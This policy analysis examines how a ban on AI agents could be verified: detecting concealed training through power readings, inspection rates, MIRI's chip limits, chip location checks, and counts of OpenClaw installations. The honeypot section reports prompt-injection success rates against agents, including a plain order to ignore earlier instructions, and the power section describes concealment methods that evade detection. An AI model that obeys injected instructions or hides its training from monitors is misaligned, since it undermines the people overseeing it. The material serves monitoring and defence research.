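Only one of the eight concealment methods the researchers tried often worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. By combining periods, they detected 44 per cent of these runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. In a small experiment, hiding training this way took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

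A one-day delay is well within the IAEA's one-month goal, but the data are simulated, and the result applies to a training run that dominates the site's power use. The simulation counts four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs as normal background, and its alarm threshold is set too high for them to trigger it. Each small training run accounts for 1.25 per cent of peak power. The 64 chips used to train DeepSWE would account for roughly the same share at a site with about 5,000 similar chips, so its training would probably not trigger the alarm either.

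Moving the meter closer to a small run wouldn't necessarily help, because the rhythm comes from many chips working in step. When Kimpson and colleagues measured training on a single A100, the rhythm changed its power use by only about 0.4 per cent. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to help the electricity grid could also flatten the signal. If it did, the verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

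Under a tool-only rule, developers could still legally train models, for example to improve translation programs and medical question-answering systems, so even a perfect training detector could not show by itself that the rule had been broken. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a shop's old letters could produce the same power readings as fine-tuning it on recordings of an agent at work. Inspectors could use a detector to choose which jobs to ask about, but because the difference is in the training data, they would have to read some of it to know whether a job was a conversion.

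### Visits and resident inspectors

The formula for random nuclear inspections also gives the chance that an inspector arrives during a conversion. For a six-day run and 12 visits a year, it is:

1 − e^(−12 × 6/365) ≈ 18 per cent

To raise the chance to 90 per cent, inspectors would have to come about 140 times a year, or every two and a half days or so. Shorter conversions soon make visits hopeless:

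| Conversion on 64 H100s, with everything prepared | Duration | Chance of a visit, at 12 a year | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, as for DeepSWE | 6 days | 18% | 140 |
| Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples | 7 hours | 1% | 2,900 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 examples | 11 minutes | 0.03% | 110,000 |

A late inspection is also less useful in a data centre than in a plutonium store, where stolen material is still missing a month later. When a training run ends, the chips return to their usual work and the operator can move the new model elsewhere. An inspector who arrives the next day may find nothing unusual unless the chips, meters or network taps recorded the run.

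Resident inspectors would eliminate the gap between visits, as continuous inspection does at large plutonium plants. But an inspector walking through a data centre would see only racks of computers. They would need to see the list of jobs, and probably the code and data, to notice a conversion. With that access, they might question a suspicious job within hours.

Operators have good reason to resist, because their code and models are among their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues discuss human auditors who could design new tests as they learn more, with strict limits on how much information they receive. AI agents might do the same work, and the operator could have the agents' memory wiped afterwards. A treaty that banned AI agents could license a few for this purpose.

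Inspectors can also talk to the staff. OpenAI credited 287 people, not counting Microsoft's, with contributing to GPT-4, and any of them might report a violation or contradict a colleague's account. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and the verifier, so that attending one would not identify anyone as an informer. This is one of the few measures governments could introduce quickly. It works best when a violation needs many people, but converting a downloaded model may need only a handful. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably expose the small-scale use of a powerful model.

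### When the only change is a scaffold

A scaffold, meaning a program that sends questions to a model and acts on the replies, may involve no training. The chip does the same kind of work whether it answers a person or a program, so a power probe would correctly classify both as inference. If inspectors regenerated a sample of the answers, they would correctly confirm that the declared model had produced them. Network links slow enough to prevent large-scale training could still carry the questions and replies.

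The scaffold can run outside the data centre, for example on a customer's laptop, sending requests over the internet and acting on the replies. The operator is then only using the chips to provide a permitted service.

Any evidence would be in the content of the requests. When an agent repairs software, each request usually contains the output of the command the model has just suggested. A verifier with access to the log might notice hundreds of such exchanges, seconds apart, with no sign of a person in between. But a programmer who pastes error messages into a chatbot produces similar text, and an agent could work at a human pace. Inspectors would need a rule for how much repetition is enough to classify a system as an agent.

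Reading everyone's requests would also be very intrusive. A less intrusive option is confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that lets an approved program examine data without showing it to the people who run the check. The program could search for signs of an agent and report only a yes or no. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that some forms of verification can already use this feature, but that it is probably not secure against every state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies.

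Baker and colleagues think that secure chips or comprehensive network taps might eventually let a verifier confirm that a powerful model stays on approved hardware and that all its uses are known. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest keeping the model's parameters inside a data centre and monitoring that site closely. This is the most plausible way to detect a scaffold, because every request to the model would have to pass through a place where someone could check it. It would apply only to models that developers had never released for download.

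Research has concentrated on training, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Developers increasingly improve results by giving a trained model more computing time on each problem. The paper finds no comprehensive framework for governing this kind of use. A tool-only rule would need such a framework from the start.

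### Readiness and response

Estimates of when verification will be ready vary widely. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special verification hardware in data centres and a shared computing site that rival governments have both checked. They deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites, so small data centres would need monitoring too.

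The UN board reports estimates for verification hardware built into AI chips that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Inspections, cameras and staff interviews are available now, but they reveal little about a small conversion unless inspectors can also read the operator's records.

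An alarm would also need follow-up, because a reading that suggests training might come from a permitted job or from ordinary inference that happens to be periodic. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence by asking for an explanation, starting an investigation, demanding more intrusive checks or calling for a temporary pause. Seven hours of fine-tuning could easily be over before the operator replied to the first request for an explanation.

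Stopping a computation is much faster. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure applies to a willing operator on its own computers, and excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act.

An unwilling operator could ignore the order. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received permission to continue, which would give a verifier some power to enforce a halt. The chips would have to resist tampering by their owner, which is still a major technical challenge, and many governments would hesitate to let a foreign body switch off their computers. Without such chips, a verifier who discovered a six-day run on its second day would have four days to get someone else to stop it.

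## What could be detected on private hardware

A verifier has no meters, job records or resident inspectors on private hardware. Nobody could watch every computer outside the declared data centres, so the verifier would have to decide how much hardware is enough to matter. The IAEA uses its significant quantity as that threshold for uranium and plutonium, and one group has proposed a similar threshold for AI chips.

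### How many chips would count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and its researchers have drafted a treaty for the purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe an agreement led by the United States and China. It would allow at most 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in any one place outside monitored facilities. It would also limit training by the total number of operations:

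| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Only in a monitored facility |
| Training below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Report first; subject to approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

The limit on post-training comes from *Article IV* of a treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two main ways of converting a tool by training.

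*Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains why the limit is 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few hobbyists own that many. Running at half their peak speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the threshold for reporting, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A secret project could therefore reach the first threshold fairly easily but would struggle to reach the second. The limit was also meant to be one that governments could enforce. According to the paper, lower limits would probably be increasingly impractical, though the limit might have to fall to eight.

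Like the eight kilograms for plutonium, the number combines a technical estimate with a judgement about what inspectors can manage. MIRI has already had to amend it. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a project that spreads training over many small sites, each below the limit. The treaty already forbade this, but the owner of any one site could deny taking part. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that with this change, such a project would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

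### A month of work on 16 chips

These limits suit a ban on superintelligence better than a ban on agents. The reinforcement learning that produced the DeepSWE agent took 9,216 H100-hours. If the work divided evenly, 16 H100s could do it in:

9,216 ÷ 16 ÷ 24 = 24 days

A verifier with a one-month detection goal, like the IAEA's for plutonium, could meet the goal and still find that the agent had been ready for nearly a week. The verifier would also have no right to visit, because the owner of a cluster of 16 H100s does not have to register it.

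The same sum can be turned round to find how small a private cluster would have to be. To finish *H* H100-hours of work in *T* days, an owner needs *n* chips:

*n* = *H* ÷ (24 × *T*)

| Conversion, with everything prepared | H100-hours | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, as for DeepSWE | 9,216 | 24 days | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples | 448 | 28 hours | 0.6 |
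| Fine-tuning on 400 examples | 11 | 41 minutes | 0.015 |

A limit of 12 H100s would make DeepSWE's training take slightly more than a month. Making the smallest fine-tuning job take that long would require a limit of 1.5 per cent of one H100, roughly the speed of a good laptop, and no government could register every computer faster than that.

The limits on operations don't help much either. DeepSWE's training would pass the reporting limit of 10²² operations only if the chips averaged more than about 30 per cent of their peak speed at ordinary training precision. Reinforcement learning often runs well below peak, because the model spends much of its time making attempts, so the owner might not have to report the run. Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples would reach only about a sixth of the limit even at full speed.

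A scaffold involves no training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a finished model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, and that this would take more invasive measures than they propose.

Any fixed limit also becomes looser as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of progress. The treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as hardware, because its drafters expect that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous.

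### What a private machine can run

Training limits also don't remove models that have already been trained. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the threshold above which the treaty bans training, but anyone can download it and run it on a single H100. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s has enough memory for the much larger GLM-4.5, and a gaming card can run the small agent Qwen3.5-9B.

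The gap between these models and the best ones is harder to estimate. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Chinese developers such as Alibaba offer many of their models for download, so six months is a reasonable rough estimate of the gap for an owner with 16 H100s.

The owner of a gaming card is further behind. Qwen3.5-9B scored 57 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, though on only 397 of the 500 tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro scored more than 74 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models than Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap is probably wider on longer, harder work than the benchmark's small repairs. Private machines can already run useful agents, so a verifier could realistically hope only to stop much stronger ones from spreading.

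### Sales records and registration

The available methods differ greatly in how soon they could raise an alarm and how small an activity they could catch:

| Method | Delay before an alarm | Smallest thing it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and registration | Can come months before a violation | The purchase of one AI chip |
| Location checks in chips | Minutes, or until the next audit | One equipped chip in the wrong country |
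| Satellites and power use | Can come during construction | Probably about 10,000 chips |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Unpredictable | A project of any size, with luck |
| Decoy servers | Seconds after an agent arrives | One agent that attacks the decoy |
| Internet scans | Up to about a day | One recognisable installation open to the internet |

Sales records can give the earliest warning, because a project has to get its chips before it can use them. The treaty's drafters suggest that governments require owners to report every cluster above the limit, check the reports against distributors' records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send in the police if they suspect concealment. Governments would also make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembles a cluster from loose chips.

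The treaty would also track new chips from the factory. The commentary in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a register of new sales would gradually cover most working chips. But Scher and colleagues argue that governments would still have to find the older ones, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

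A register would record who owns a chip, but not how they use it. The owner of a single H100 could use it for medical images one week and run an agent on it the next. Purchases are easier to interpret in the nuclear case, because there are few innocent reasons to buy eight kilograms of plutonium, while most people who buy one AI chip have an ordinary reason. The register would probably exclude gaming cards, because the drafters chose their limit partly to avoid covering consumers.

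### Location checks built into chips

Some chips could report where they are. In one method, servers in several countries send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

A slow connection can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key, the secret code it uses to prove its identity, as the main weak point. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

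American law does not yet require such checks. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. It would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add the act to the annual defence bill along with two other export controls. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating, and a final text was expected in December.

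*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough to meet it. Rehman objects that an owner could prepare for a scheduled audit, and wants random or short-notice visits like the IAEA's. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, defends the choice of methods because audits can cover sites that are not online.

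The chip industry disputes whether automatic checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

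Other evidence supports Foster. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The CAIS Action Fund reports working prototypes on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in. None of this shows that the checks would withstand a determined state, but smugglers are a weaker opponent.

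For a ban on agents, the larger difficulty is that the checks cover only the location of exported chips. A chip that an American company sells to an American buyer falls outside the export rules, and an exported chip can run an agent all day while staying where it is supposed to be. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. That would come closer to a register of private hardware, though a licensed owner could still run any software.

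### Buildings, power and people

Large clusters are much easier to find than small ones. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the power needed for the chips alone rises from a household load to that of a large factory. The table combines that figure with the treaty drafters' estimates of how hard each size would be to find. The last two columns assume that work divides evenly, which becomes unrealistic for the largest clusters:

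| H100s | Power for the chips | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time for DeepSWE's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easy | 3 hours | Minutes |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | About an hour |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Unclear | 12 days | 9 hours |
| 100 | 70 kW | Quite difficult at about this size and below | 4 months | 4 days |
| 16 | 11 kW | Challenging | 2 years | 24 days |

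Intelligence services can look for the biggest sites by their size and electricity demand. A satellite may give months of warning by showing one before anyone switches it on. Governments might or might not find a cluster of 1,000 chips, which could carry out a banned training run in under two weeks. Sixteen chips use about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car, so neither satellite images nor electricity bills would distinguish them from a small workshop.

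That leaves the people involved. As in a declared data centre, whistleblowers are likelier to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation. With *n* people, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

For a team of 287, the number of people OpenAI credited for GPT-4, the chance that someone exposes the project is 94 per cent. For a team of three it is 3 per cent, and probably less in practice, since a small team can choose its members for their loyalty. MIRI expects someone to expose a training network of tens of thousands of small sites, because technicians would have to visit every site. Converting a single downloaded model requires no such visits.

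Spies and intercepted messages might also reveal a small project. Intelligence agencies can work without the other government's permission, but Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to check what the agencies report. The draft treaty also provides for challenge inspections, which could settle a suspicion quickly, but only after someone has come to suspect a particular place.

### Decoys for AI agents

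An agent that acts on the internet may be visible even if the computer it runs on is not. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried to observe such agents with honeypots, which are decoy servers that look easy to break into. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how the decoys distinguish AI agents from ordinary hacking programs and people.

The researchers hid written instructions in the server's greeting, in some of its files and in its replies to common commands. An ordinary hacking program can't understand the instructions, so a visitor that follows them is either a person or an AI agent. The two can be told apart by speed. In tests, agents built on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Success depended heavily on the wording. Instructions presented as an important message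 always gave the test agents a new task, but got them to reveal their original instructions only 40 per cent of the time. A plain order to ignore earlier instructions worked 82 per cent of the time on one kind of agent and only 6 per cent on another.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions with its decoys in about three months and found eight possible AI agents. One replied so slowly that the researchers thought it was probably a person. By December 2025, the project's dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, or about one per 1.2 million interactions. Only three of the 14 had also replied quickly enough to pass the speed test.

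These figures suggest that AI agents made up a tiny part of ordinary attacks on this kind of server before 2026, but they are weak evidence about agents in general. Reworr and Volkov had servers at only ten internet addresses and monitored one common type of remote login. They point out that attackers seeking better-protected targets would have no reason to connect to these servers. Most agents never attack anything, and one that does bookkeeping, for example, would not appear in the count.

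Decoys can miss a lot, as a known attack from the same period shows. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, with agents doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worry about the same kind of attack being run with an open model on private computers, where no provider could see it.

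They expect offensive agents to vary their behaviour, which makes them hard to recognise, and to blend in with the legitimate agents that companies already use. They recommend more decoys, digital identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and a global exchange where companies could pool their evidence. In principle, a complete ban on agents would make part of this easier because an illegal agent would have no legal ones to hide among, although it could still hide among the many ordinary automated programs.

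All these methods work only after the agent is running. A decoy may detect it in seconds, but the conversion is finished by then, so there is no warning time. The alarm still helps limit the damage, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research indicating that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances of success.

### Counting OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives the best evidence so far of how well outsiders can count agents on other people's computers. It is a free scaffold, written by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, that connects a language model to a user's email, calendar, chat apps and other services and lets the model use them. It spread very quickly in the last week of January 2026.

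Several security companies searched the internet for OpenClaw. A scanner contacts public internet addresses on the port that OpenClaw normally uses and looks for its characteristic reply. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security company Bitsight scanned the whole public internet this way every day, and each scan took only a few hours. Censys, which maps devices on the internet, describes a similar search in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported on 9 February that a third company, SecurityScorecard, had found a problem on the same scale.

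Later counts differed much more. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares a SecurityScorecard figure from February with a new Censys search at the end of March. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, repeats a far higher figure for late March:

| Date in 2026 | Installations | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
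| 1–27 January | Almost 1,000 | Distinct installations in Bitsight's routine scans | Cruz |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Exposed installations found by Censys | Censys |
| 27 January – 8 February | More than 30,000 | Distinct installations over Bitsight's daily scans | Cruz |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's peak figure | CyberDesserts |
| Late March | About 500,000 or more | Reported as facing the internet | *ASTELD* |
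| 31 March | 63,070 | Confirmed live by Censys on that day | CyberDesserts |

The two figures for late March differ by a factor of about eight, partly because search methods differ. Some searches identify OpenClaw by several technical features of its reply, while others count it only if the reply names the program. CyberDesserts notes that counts from these two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day. A verifier would need a much more consistent measure to tell whether a ban was working.

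A verifier scanning daily could find an installation that is open to the internet within about a day, compared with the IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium. Scans also detected growth from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 installations in under a week, which a count of chips would not have revealed.

The total number of installations is unknown because the scans miss every one that doesn't accept outside connections. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Other installations sit behind private networks or encrypted tunnels, and Censys found no reliable public figure for how many do. If an owner closes the port, the installation drops out of the count but the agent keeps running, so closed ports may explain part of the fall between February and the end of March.

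About half of the 63,070 visible instances were on servers belonging to the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, rather than on private hardware, and a verifier could treat those servers as declared data centres. OpenClaw users also usually connect it to a model that a company runs for them, and that company could look for agents in its own records. Someone who runs a downloaded model and a home-made scaffold on a computer at home avoids both checks, though they may not be trying to hide anything.

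In March 2026 China imposed a modest restriction, telling state enterprises and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bank employees had to declare any copies they already had, so even a government with extensive powers over its own institutions began by relying on self-reporting.

### How early a warning could come

The policy researcher Miles Brundage favours an international inspectorate for AI and thinks the nuclear comparison is better than many people assume. His paper *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, and another, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons.

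That comparison is between chip suppliers and owners of nuclear bombs. A closer match for TSMC would be the 18 civilian enrichment plants and five commercial reprocessing plants that Kuperman and colleagues counted in 2012. The chip industry is more concentrated even than those plants, so Brundage's conclusion still holds for new chips. It doesn't apply to chips that owners already have, or to amounts as small as those in a conversion. Brundage expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres fairly easily, but that the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still.

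Brundage is also less hopeful about warning time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, but he thinks an important change to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds. He calls this plausible but not self-evident, and allows that the most dangerous activities may take months. Measured conversion times support both parts of this view, since installing a scaffold takes minutes while training a capable model from scratch takes weeks on thousands of chips. Brundage hopes that trusted AI auditors could eventually make inspections fast enough to keep up with such changes, but the auditors would still need access to the computer in question.

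*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the military-affairs magazine *War on the Rocks*, is about access. It begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish a bomb test from an earthquake, but they were also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

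Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, made worse by a feedback loop. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors may see. Opponents of the agreement use the resulting doubt about its compliance to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't break the loop, because software that can detect a banned training run in a data centre's records can also reveal how the laboratory works. He recommends monitoring systems that report only whether the inspected side is complying and let that side confirm that no other information was passed on.

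He is writing about large training runs in known facilities, but his argument is stronger for private hardware. To distinguish an agent from a tool on a home computer, a verifier would have to look at its programs and messages, which contain ordinary people's secrets. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case. Few governments that object to foreign inspectors in a data centre would let them inspect every laptop.

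Daley adds that detecting a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenges. Even these measures would be too late for a seven-hour fine-tuning job on unregistered computers.

Others look for warning in the steps that come before conversion. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, so their treaty starts with the chips. They consider the objection that this still leaves too little time, because a country that kept its chips could break the agreement and build quickly. If governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more. They chose the milder version to keep the benefits of existing AI, and rely on strong verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. Wohlstetter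 faced the same choice with plutonium and wanted to restrict the material itself.

Chip purchases are a useful early sign of a project that needs thousands of chips, but they give no warning of a conversion on a graphics card that the owner bought years ago to play games. The only earlier step common to almost all private conversions is the publication, leak or theft of a capable model. Training Qwen3-32B took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, seven times the treaty's limit, and the methods for declared data centres could detect a run that large. If governments enforced the limit on such runs, people at home could convert only the models already in circulation, plus whatever smaller ones improved methods made possible. Once a developer has put a stronger model online, no later step that a verifier could watch takes longer than the download.
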